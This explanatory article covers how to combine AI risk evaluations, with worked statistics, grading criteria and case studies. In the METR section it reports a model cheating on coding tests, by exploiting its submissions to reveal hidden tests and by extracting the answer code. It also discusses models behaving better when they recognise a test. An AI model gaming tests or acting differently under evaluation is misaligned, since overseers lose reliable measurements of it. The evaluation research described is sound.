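# Aggregating AI risk evaluations: high-quality evidence only, or all available results

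## What an aggregate AI risk evaluation combines

An aggregate AI risk evaluation is a single estimate, score or grade based on several tests of AI systems. Each test covers only a small part of a risk, and two tests of the same model can give very different results, so governments and researchers who want an overall view have to combine results. They must first decide which ones to include.

In a hypothetical case, twenty studies have measured how often a model completes the steps of a dangerous laboratory task. In two careful studies, the testers gave the model good tools, fixed their scoring rules in advance and published every run. These studies found success rates of 30% and 40%. The other eighteen have various weaknesses, and their results average 10%. Averaging only the careful studies gives 35%, while averaging all twenty equally gives 12.5%. The first average uses only two results,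 so an unusual result in either study would change it a lot. The second uses more results, but most of them may be wrong in the same direction.

The restricted set contains only the results that pass a stated quality threshold, here the two careful studies. The full set contains every result that a search finds, whatever its quality.

### Kinds of evidence

A domain is a class of risk that people test and report separately, such as cyberattack, biological misuse or deception. A source is one study, benchmark run or evaluator's report that supplies a result, such as one laboratory's virology test of one model. Sources vary a good deal, and the grading sheets of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, include examples of most kinds.

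Benchmarks are the most common kind of evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so different teams can run it on different models. ProtocolQA, which OpenAI used on its model GPT-5.5, has 108 short-answer questions about laboratory protocols and a human baseline from 19 people with PhDs. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but a benchmark can no longer rank models once they all score near the top. Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had saturated nearly all of its capture-the-flag tests (hacking exercises with a hidden token to find).

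In a red-team test, people try to get the model to give harmful help. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They found it strong at pulling together published work and weak at anything that needed a new approach. Findings like these are more informative than a percentage, but they are much harder to average with percentages from other tests.

Human trials come closer to answering the question most people care about. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with AI help and another without it, and the difference between their results measures what the AI added. Such trials are scarce, and according to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run one on the flagship model under review. Google DeepMind cited preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial, but in material that draws on its report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro.

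An aggregate evaluation may also include developers' own reports, chiefly the system cards that companies publish with new models. A system card may contain all the other kinds of evidence, but the company that sells the model writes it. Almost no company obtains an independent review of these evaluations, and the institute's reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay their external testers. A developer's report and a contractor's report on the same model may therefore be less independent than they look.

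### Capability, behaviour and risk

These sources also measure different things. A capability is what a model can do when testers try hard to bring it out. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort they use to do this. A behaviour is what the model does under particular conditions, such as refusing a harmful request or lying about its actions. Risk is the likelihood and severity of real-world harm. It depends on the model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, the people who use the model and the physical obstacles they face.

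The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs RepliBench, a benchmark of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without prompting. The score is evidence of component skills, so anyone using it to estimate the probability of escape has to make further assumptions.

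Developers routinely make such inferences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes comparing a new model's capabilities with those of earlier models to infer relative risk. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already assessed, developers have some reason to think it poses less biological risk. But the comparison covers only capability, and the report excludes the effectiveness of new safeguards, the alignment of models and the monitoring of harm after release from its guidance.

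A model's risk rating can depend on whether safeguards are included. Meta found that its Muse Spark model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats without safeguards, but rated the remaining risk with safeguards as "moderate or lower". If an aggregator files both ratings under "biological risk" and takes the middle, the result measures neither the risk without safeguards nor the risk with them.

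### The basic statistical terms

Suppose, then, that every source in a domain does aim at the same quantity. The results will still differ, and it helps to split each one into parts:

*result = true value + bias + the source's own deviation + chance*

**Bias** is error in one direction that does not shrink as more results of the same kind are added. For example, Meta ran its most sensitive chemical and biological tests on an isolated computer cluster where the model had no external tools. The institute's grading sheet therefore describes the result as a lower-bound estimate, and ten more tests without tools would also come out low.

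**Sampling error** is chance error from testing a limited number of cases, and it shrinks as the number of cases grows. For example, a model that would get half of all possible protocol questions right might by chance get 60 of ProtocolQA's 108 right.

A **confidence interval** expresses that chance error as a range. If testers repeated a test many times with new questions of the same kind and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. A model that answers half of 108 questions correctly has a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 59%. With 350 questions, the length of a virology test that OpenAI also used, the interval narrows to roughly 45% to 55%.

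**Between-source spread** is the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of the true results across sources. It would remain even if every source had unlimited cases. For example, two benchmarks measure how often models refuse harmful biology questions. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the prompts, but only 15% did on SOSBench-Bio, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a post about a platform run by Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China. Adding similar prompts to each benchmark would probably not close this gap, because the benchmarks contain different kinds of questions.

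Averaging many sources reduces chance error and the deviations of individual sources, but not the bias they share. The results alone cannot reveal that bias, because twenty studies that all run ten points low agree with one another as well as twenty accurate ones do. The two careful studies in the invented case matter because their methods give a reason, independent of their results, to think their bias is small. An ordinary confidence interval around a benchmark score covers only sampling error, so a large, badly designed test yields a narrow interval around the wrong value.

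### Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI launched its platform with a report for the third quarter of 2025, covering models from 15 developers in four domains: cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. The platform's figures come from benchmarks that measure either dangerous skills or behaviour. Among the skill benchmarks, WMDP-Cyber tests knowledge of cyberattacks and BioLP-Bench tests the ability to find faults in biological protocols. Among the behaviour benchmarks, StrongReject tests resistance to 31 jailbreak methods (ways of getting round a model's refusals) and MASK tests honesty.

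Concordia reports a Capability Score, a Safety Score and a Risk Index. A highly capable model can still have a low Risk Index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat human experts at planning cloning experiments and GPT-5 came close to them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, yet the Claude and GPT families had consistently low Risk Indices in all four domains. They were also the only families to stay above 80 on StrongReject throughout. A low index for a capable model makes sense as long as its safeguards hold, but it does not show how capable the model would be for an attacker who gets past them.

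A result appears to qualify if it comes from a benchmark on Concordia's list. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* doesn't explain how the Risk Index is calculated, how benchmarks are chosen or how missing scores are handled, and it refers readers to the full report for details. It names five benchmarks for biology, three for cyber offence, two for chemistry and only one for loss of control, MASK, which Concordia treats as a proxy and early warning. The highest Risk Index to date rose most in loss of control, by 50% over the year, compared with 38% in biology, 31% in cyber offence and 17% in chemistry. When a domain has few tests, the percentage alone doesn't show whether a large change is real or reflects a quirk of one benchmark.

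The 2025 figures are also out of date. The top score then on CyBench, a capture-the-flag benchmark, was 40.0. Anthropic has since reported 96% for Claude Opus 4.7 on a 35-challenge subset, though with a different model, a different selection of tasks and its own testing software. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, records the launch of version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, 2026, and an August update under a headline about risk indices rising severalfold. Anyone joining the old series to the new one should first check whether the scale changed along with the models.

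### The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* grades companies, whereas Concordia scores models. It covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Only four are safety benchmarks or benchmark collections. Most of the others concern what a company does or discloses, and one records a policy position: whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

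The Future of Life Institute accepts a wide range of evidence and sets no quality threshold for individual studies. Its staff gathered system cards, research papers, policy documents, blog posts, interviews, benchmark results and credible news reports up to June 3, 2026, preferring companies' own documents to secondary accounts. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts read the evidence in their areas of expertise and assigned letter grades, using whatever weights they thought right. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area, then averaged the results across the six areas.

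The reviewers separate strong evidence from weak using their own judgment, so they can discount a poor test that a formula would count in full. But the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement among seven reviewers or grades as far apart as A and F. The areas are averaged equally even though existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so an indicator in the smaller area carries on average two and a half times the weight. Letter grades also make small differences look large. OpenAI's overall score is 2.28, just under the 2.3 that the grading scale assigns to a C+. The institute's two-page scorecard shows a C, while the results text of the full report calls the same score a C+.

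Missing evidence mostly counts against a company. The grading sheets for biological and cyber testing list DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral as "Not Mentioned". Z.ai had published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but the institute noted that the score was unrelated to risk assessment. Z.ai and the other three companies all received an F for risk assessment. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did not answer the survey, and participation is one of the indicators.

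The institute concedes that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. An F for risk assessment therefore means that reviewers saw little or no testing by the developer. Another aggregate may still include test results for the same developer's models. In Concordia's 2025 report, for example, the Risk Indices for earlier DeepSeek and Qwen models (Qwen is Alibaba's family) spiked and then fell in three domains.

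### How uneven the evidence is

Some gaps in an aggregate evaluation exist because there is little research to include. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that drew on more than 100 experts and on evidence published before December 2025, describes the evidence as uneven. Harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities have robust empirical support. For other risks, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

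Evidence is incomplete even for the well-supported risks. Scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery made with AI are well documented, yet Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. The documented cases prove that these harms occur but do not give their rate, which an aggregate usually needs. For biological weapons, there are many tests of what models know, but much less evidence on how far material barriers still stop a would-be attacker. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every evaluation it recognises errs in the same direction, and adding more such evaluations does not correct the error.

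A table in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists evidence and severity separately for each risk. As evidence for misuse and crime, it lists many incidents and strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud. For critical systems, it lists more high-risk deployments and rising risks of failure and overreliance, which describe growing exposure more than observed harm. Combining evidence and severity into one score would hide that difference, because a severe risk with weak evidence could score the same as a milder risk with strong evidence.

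### Rarely tested domains and rare events

Evidence can be thin because few studies have tested a domain, or because the event is rare and produces few failures per trial, however many studies there are. People often confuse these two problems.

Suppose a domain has one study, in which a model gave dangerous advice in 300 of 1,000 trials. The event is common and the estimate looks precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 33%. But with only one source, nobody can estimate how much results vary between sources, and a second team with different prompts might find 10% or 60%. Suppose another domain is well tested, with forty studies of 100 trials each and no failures. A standard approximation puts the upper end of the 95% interval at three divided by the number of trials, here 3 in 4,000, or 0.075%. At that rate, a model handling ten million similar requests would still fail 7,500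 times. The calculation also assumes that the trials were independent and that the tests resembled real use.

When a domain has only one study, evaluators need results from other teams and other methods, or a justified way to borrow evidence from better-tested domains. They need far more trials to study a rare event, or harder conditions under which failures happen often enough to measure.

A record of zero failures is especially easy to misread when few people have looked for failures. When the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded whistleblower protection at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation. That absence could mean that retaliation is rare at these companies or that employees have no safe way to report it.

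## Deciding what to measure and grading each result

A test can be good evidence about one quantity and poor evidence about another, so an aggregator has to define the quantity before judging any result. The definition must specify the model, the elicitation, the event that counts and the population of cases. The aggregator then writes a rule for which results to include before grading any of them.

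### Defining the quantity

The spreadsheet should identify each model by its version and safeguards. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied both the final version and one that METR describes as "railfree" (METR, 2026). A success rate for one may not hold for the other, so an entry that lists only "GPT-5.6 Sol" is incomplete.

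The right elicitation method depends on the purpose of the estimate. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of a network of nine countries and the European Union agree that evaluators should state their objective before they develop or run a test, and then aim for either best-case performance or performance in expected use. Best-case performance suits estimates of biological misuse, because an attacker has strong reason to keep trying. Ordinary prompts are better for estimating how often ordinary users get bad medical advice.

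The population of cases is the range of situations that the estimate should cover. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, is quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) as saying it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings tested. Even within those settings, the mix of cases matters. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that a plain refusal rate treats all harmful requests as equally common. They propose a correction:

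*calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real conversations*

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of prompts for hateful content. In a large sample of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% and hateful content 0.14%. Multiplying these shares by the rates at which the model failed to refuse gives calibrated frequencies of about 1 and 7 per 100,000 conversations. This method works for everyday harms if the benchmark's prompts resemble real ones, but it works badly for a rare, determined attacker, who hardly appears in a sample of ordinary chats and may do far more damage than everyone else in it.

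### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of event can matter more than everything else in the definition, as in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this does not measure how long the agent runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

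GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, treating the runs with cheating differently each time.

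| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, even though they come from the same runs of the same model. The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate covers only an eightfold range and includes neither of the other two estimates. That interval takes METR's definition of success as given, so it doesn't account for uncertainty about how to define success.

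Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so this compromise is less neutral than it sounds. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes raised the estimate far above the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

The right treatment depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much legitimate software work the model can do should count cheating as failure. Someone estimating how often agents break rules should count instances of cheating, and would learn little from any of the three horizons. Comparisons with earlier models should also use the 11.3-hour figure, because METR normally counts cheating as failure. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend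 to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

An aggregator who collects time horizons from several evaluators without checking this definition could average a value of 11 with one of 270. Grading the studies more carefully would not prevent this, since both studies could be excellent.

### Writing the inclusion rule before seeing results

An inclusion rule sets out which results qualify and what happens to duplicates, late arrivals and reports with missing details. In the hypothetical case of the laboratory task, it might read as follows:

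*Include every test of the named model version, with web search available, that reports how often the model completed a protocol step correctly. Accept results published by 1 October. Merge reports of the same test. Log later results separately, and add them only at the next update.*

The aggregator should write down the criteria for grading studies before seeing the results, because almost every study has some defect and it is easy to find one in a study whose result is unwelcome. Suppose an aggregator has already seen the two careful results, 30% and 40%, and then decides that a study needs two independent graders, which the second study lacked. The restricted estimate falls from 35% to 30%. The requirement may be sensible, but nobody can tell whether the aggregator would have imposed it if the second study had found 20%.

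Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) used a written rule to choose works for *EvalSafetyGap*, their survey of research on AI evaluation and safety. They accepted works in English from January 2018 to mid-June 2026 that addressed at least one of eight topics and gave enough detail to identify what the researchers had studied. Their search found 2,734 records. After removing 527 duplicates, they screened the other 2,207, assessed 389 in full and kept 373. When a preprint and a conference paper described the same study, they counted it once. They documented 11 papers from a later search but left them out of the total.

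Like many such exercises, the survey also lacks independent duplicate screening, in which two people apply the rule separately. Ulurmak and Kurban leave this to future updates. Without it, we can't measure how often another reader would have decided differently, and most exclusions came at the early stage, when a reader sees only a title and an abstract.

People who aggregate AI risk evaluations can seldom work without knowing the results, because a new model's headline results are in the news within hours. They can still publish a dated rule and record every later change with the reason for it, so that readers can recalculate the estimate under the original rule.

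### Five questions about each source

The aggregator grades each qualifying result by asking whether the test measures the claimed risk, whether the elicitation was adequate, whether anyone checked the scoring, who ran the test, and whether they reported it fully. These five questions cover most of what can go wrong.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats AI evaluations as laboratory experiments and asks which claims each measurement supports. A model that picks the right answer from four options may not be able to produce it without seeing the options. Likewise, benchmarks like BioLP-Bench test whether a model can find errors that researchers planted in a published protocol, which is not direct evidence that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. The result may be valid for the narrower skill, so the aggregator should mark it down only as evidence for the broader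 claim.

Refusal rates are often a poor measure of safety. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score very well on a refusal test but fail people in a crisis. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to define a pass and a fail precisely, and to count both harmful answers and needless refusals.

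Weak elicitation lowers scores on capability tests, so the aggregator should record the likely direction of the error as well as a grade. Tests of behaviour are harder to judge. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and that a model may handle the first message well but respond badly by the fifth. A test that uses only single prompts would make such a model look safer than it is.

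But tests can also overstate how often models misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how models respond to warnings in tests and in real use. Models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test as well as the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The usual worry is the reverse, that models that recognise a test will behave better in it than in real use. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. Such a test could therefore deserve a good grade for ranking models and a poor one for estimating how often they misbehave.

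**Scoring.** METR's figures would have been badly wrong if nobody had looked for cheating, because an automatic scorer might have recorded the stolen answers as successes. The international network recommends checks such as reading transcripts even when resources are limited. When an AI model grades the results, Anthropic recommends comparing its grades with those of human experts.

The aggregator should also redo simple arithmetic. Yu and colleagues apply their calibration formula to four categories, and two of the results don't match the inputs. For violence and extremism, a refusal rate of 80.6% and a share of 0.79% should give about 0.15%, but the paper prints about 1.15%. For sexual content, the inputs give about 0.9%, but the paper prints 0.12%. The published results therefore make violence almost ten times as frequent as sexual content, when the formula makes it about a sixth as frequent.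 These errors don't undermine the formula, but anyone who copied the results into an aggregate would have the two categories in the wrong order.

A record of who ran a test needs more detail than the label "independent". METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve its post. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. Anthropic had the right to veto a later METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions. That review relied solely on Anthropic's own report, so an aggregator should treat it as a check on existing evidence, not as a second test.

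A developer's right to block publication matters even when it approves the published reports in full. If developers block some unfavourable reviews, the published ones will look better on average, and reading them carefully won't reveal that others are missing. The aggregator should record what rights the developer had over publication as well as what it did.

The terms for outside evaluators have begun to change. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a METR team and lists independence, including holding no equity in the company, among evaluators' needs. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the upper two can publish without Anthropic's approval and publicly challenge redactions, while those in the lowest, including the biosecurity non-profit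 SecureBio, need approval to publish. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, which experts have said threatens the evaluators' independence.

A full report describes each evaluation separately and gives its model version, elicitation, scoring rule, number of cases and uncertainty. Few benchmarks come close to this standard. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) specified which risks they covered. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an earlier review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Public collections of results often omit such details too.

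Applied to METR's test, the five questions produce a mixed profile:

| Question | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Does it measure the risk claimed? | Partly. Skill at software tasks is one input to the risk of automated AI research. |
| Was the elicitation adequate? | Unclear. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, but thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. |
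| Did anyone check the scoring? | Yes. METR looked for cheating and showed its effect on the result. |
| Who ran it? | An outside non-profit, with OpenAI's approval required for publication. |
| Did they report it fully? | Mostly. METR defines cheating and gives intervals for two estimates, but no cheating rate. |

The most useful fact about this source is that its evaluators were careful and still could not get a firm number, and a single grade of "good" or "fair" would hide that fact.

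### Sample size and missing information

The number of cases belongs in its own column, separate from the quality grade. The aggregator will account for a small study's sampling error when calculating the estimate's uncertainty, so lowering the study's grade for the same reason would penalise it twice. Including size in the grade would also let a large sample make up for bad design. A multiple-choice test with 5,000 questions could get the same grade as a careful trial with 40 participants.

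Graders also need to keep "unknown" separate from "poor". If the testers report that they gave the model no tools, the elicitation was poor for a best-case estimate. If they don't mention tools, the elicitation might have been excellent, and an email to them could settle the matter. The F grades for risk assessment in the *AI Safety Index* did not make this distinction.

Counting unreported information as a failure would affect some domains more than others. The international network has not settled how much evaluators should share when their methods could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. A biology team may leave out its best prompts for that reason, while a team that measures political bias can publish everything. Excluding all incomplete reports could therefore remove careful work from the domains where evidence is most needed. It is better to code each answer as "yes", "no"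 or "not stated", and to calculate the estimate both with and without the sources whose key answers are missing.

### Three sets of criteria

Yu and colleagues, Ulurmak and Kurban, and Anthropic all published criteria in 2026 that an aggregator could borrow, but designed them for different purposes.

Yu and colleagues judge the benchmark itself. They make ten recommendations, based on safety engineering and measurement theory, and provide a checklist for benchmark designers. Their main complaints are that 81% of benchmarks test only known, predefined risks and that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. These criteria are good for judging whether a test measures the risk it is meant to measure. But two teams can run the same well-designed benchmark with very different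 levels of care, so a good grade for the benchmark doesn't necessarily apply to every result from it.

Ulurmak and Kurban grade each study separately, recording its evidence tier, its risk of bias and their confidence in it. High confidence generally means peer-reviewed methods or sufficiently detailed reporting. Moderate confidence covers useful studies with limits such as preprint status or a narrow range of models, and low-confidence studies serve only as background. The two authors keep system cards and company reports apart from the academic literature. That makes sense for a survey of research, but it would leave an aggregate of current AI risks with very little to draw on, because much of the evidence about new models comes from those documents. Peer review is also a poor substitute for checking elicitation. A peer-reviewed paper that tested an old model without tools may be less useful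 than a detailed system card.

Their most useful rule is to grade a source separately for each claim it is used to support, so the same document may get several grades. A study can be strong evidence that an intervention works on one model but weak evidence that it works on others. A system card can be authoritative about the protocol a company says it used without being independent evidence that its model is safer than a rival's.

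Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives practical advice on designing, running and reporting tests, all of which the company does with its own models. It acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests someone built. Its definition of a safety evaluation covers behaviour but not specific capabilities, so its advice best suits refusal and behaviour tests. A test of whether a model can find software vulnerabilities needs different criteria, starting with how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

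The academic teams disagree about what should happen after grading. Yu and colleagues want evaluators to turn benchmark scores into estimates of likelihood and severity, which are closer to what engineers mean by risk. Ulurmak and Kurban refuse to pool incompatible outcomes and prefer to report capability, behaviour and company disclosure separately. The first approach gives decision-makers a usable number, but every conversion adds assumptions, such as the share of real conversations that involve a given harm. An aggregator who uses this approach should grade those assumptions as well as the tests.

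### Whether the grades can be trusted

Medical researchers have used quality scales for decades, with discouraging results. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis*, Jüni, Witschi and colleagues (1999) took 17 trials comparing two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in surgical patients. They used each of 25 published quality scales to score the trials and divide them into high and low quality.

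With six of the scales, the high-quality trials showed little difference between the drugs, while the low-quality trials favoured the newer one. With seven others, the high-quality trials favoured the newer drug and the low-quality trials did not. With the remaining twelve, high- and low-quality trials gave similar results. A reviewer who kept only the trials rated high-quality could have reached either conclusion, depending on which published scale they used.

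A total score combines different aspects of a study's quality. One scale may give many points for clear reporting and few for how researchers measured the outcome, while another does the opposite. An AI evaluation that gave the model no tools could score four out of five by doing everything else well. Another with good elicitation but incomplete reporting and an in-house team might score three. A threshold of four would keep the first, despite its serious bias, and exclude the second, which is more informative.

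Jüni and colleagues had more success with individual features. When the people assessing the outcome knew which drug a patient had received, the trials exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by about 35% on average. The interval ran from 1% to 57%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, the result points to a specific problem that reviewers can look for. A close equivalent in AI evaluations is when graders know which company's model wrote an answer.

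A grade can become outdated even if it was sound when assigned. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, had unusually good credentials. Professional developers screened the tasks before OpenAI released it in 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

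OpenAI chose tasks that models failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But those faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of the 500. Nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting a few points, because faulty tests make models look worse while prior exposure makes them look better. In 2026 OpenAI also audited and downgraded SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, so an aggregator who had switched to it for better evidence would have had to revise the grades again.

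### What this means for a hard cut-off

A hard cut-off on a total score is therefore difficult to defend, because a small difference in grading can decide whether a result counts fully or not at all. In the laboratory example, suppose a third study, with a success rate of 12%, falls one point short of the threshold. Including it would lower the restricted average from 35% to about 27%. Using the total score as a weight would make the change less abrupt, but the weights would still depend on the scale.

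Cut-offs work better for specific defects that no other strength can make up for. An aggregator can exclude a result because it concerns the wrong model version, counts a different event or relies on scoring the testers know is broken. The inclusion rule should name these defects in advance. For everything else, the aggregator should keep the answers to the five questions separate and recalculate the estimate with one condition changed at a time, for example by including tests the developer ran. Each grade also needs a date, so that when an audit discredits a benchmark, the aggregator can find every result that relied on it.

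## How error grows when few good results remain

A strict inclusion rule can leave a domain with only one or two studies. Even if they are excellent, their average may be far from the true value, because each ran a limited number of trials and each team tested in its own way.

As a running example, suppose an aggregator wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice, and the average across all sound ways of testing it is 10%. Each good study has 50 trials. The studies' true rates differ because teams write different prompts and set different thresholds for "dangerous". The between-source spread is 4 percentage points, and the studies have no shared bias.

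### The variance of an average

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. It is convenient here because the variances of independent errors can be added together, while their standard deviations cannot.

Differences between sources contribute a variance of 4 × 4 = 16 squared percentage points, and chance contributes the rest. A single trial produces either a failure (100%) or no failure (0%), so at a failure rate of 10% its variance is 10 × 90 = 900. Averaging 50 independent trials divides this by 50, which leaves 18. A single study's total variance is therefore 16 + 18 = 34, and its typical error is the square root of that, about 5.8 percentage points.

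Averaging *k* independent studies with *n* trials each divides both parts by *k*:

*variance of the average = (between-source variance ÷ k) + (trial variance ÷ kn)*

With two studies, the variance is 17 and the typical error is 4.1 points; with twenty, they fall to 1.7 and 1.3 points. Keeping only two of twenty equally good studies would therefore roughly triple the error. In practice the choice is harder, because the studies that aggregators exclude are usually worse and may share a bias.

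### Why a bigger study cannot replace a second one

The number of trials per study appears only in the last term of the formula. Expanding a single study from 50 trials to 5,000 reduces the chance part from 18 to 0.18 but leaves the other 16 unchanged. The typical error falls from 5.8 points to just over 4, and adding more trials cannot bring it below 4. Two studies of 50 trials have the same typical error as one study of 900. Three studies of 50 trials have a typical error of 3.4 points, which is lower than a single study of any size can reach.

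If 56 teams each ran one trial, the average of their results would also have a typical error of about 4 points. A single study with a million trials therefore estimates the average across sources no more accurately than those 56 trials do.

A funder who can pay for 1,000 trials should split them across multiple studies. One study of 1,000 trials gives a typical error of 4.1 points, five studies of 200 give 2.0, and twenty studies of 50 give 1.3. But each new team adds costs for staff and software, so the best number of studies is smaller than this arithmetic suggests.

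Medical statisticians use the same two-part variance in meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies. *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta‐analysis* includes an example in which every study becomes ten times larger, but the estimate of the average across possible studies gets no more precise because that would take more studies.

The first term matters only if the aggregator wants an average that applies beyond the studies in hand. Someone who asks how often a model fails on one team's fixed prompts, under that team's scoring rule, can drop the term, and extra trials then keep reducing the error. This is close to the distinction between random-effects models, which let the true value vary across studies, and fixed-effect models, which assume one value for all of them. *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models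 for meta-analysis* (2010) explains that the two use similar formulas but make fundamentally different assumptions. An estimate of "biological risk" almost always needs the first term, because the 108 particular questions are of interest only as evidence about the wider risk.

### When nobody knows the spread

The example took the 4-point spread as given. A real aggregator has to estimate it from the same few studies, whose results can agree much more closely than the true spread would suggest. With two studies from the running example, the standard deviation calculated from their results has a 38% chance of being less than half the true one. With twenty studies, the chance is below one in a thousand.

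Common methods treat the estimated spread as exact. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes this as a hidden assumption that is safe only with a reasonably large number of studies. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2016) examines the two-study case in rare diseases, where researchers often have no prospect of a third trial.

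One remedy is to use a larger multiplier. When the spread is known, a 95% interval extends 1.96 typical errors on either side of the average. When statisticians must estimate the spread from the studies, they can replace 1.96 with a larger value from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the chance that the estimate is too small. *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) credits two pairs of statisticians with independently proposing such intervals. If the studies are the same size, the multiplier depends only on the number of studies.

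| Good studies | Typical error (points) | 95% margin, spread known | 95% multiplier, spread unknown | 95% margin, spread unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | ±11.4 | none | none |
| 2 | 4.1 | ±8.1 | 12.7 | ±52 |
| 3 | 3.4 | ±6.6 | 4.3 | ±14.5 |
| 5 | 2.6 | ±5.1 | 2.8 | ±7.2 |
| 20 | 1.3 | ±2.6 | 2.1 | ±2.7 |

The last column applies the multiplier to the true typical error. An actual pair of studies could give a much narrower or wider margin, depending on how close their results happened to be.

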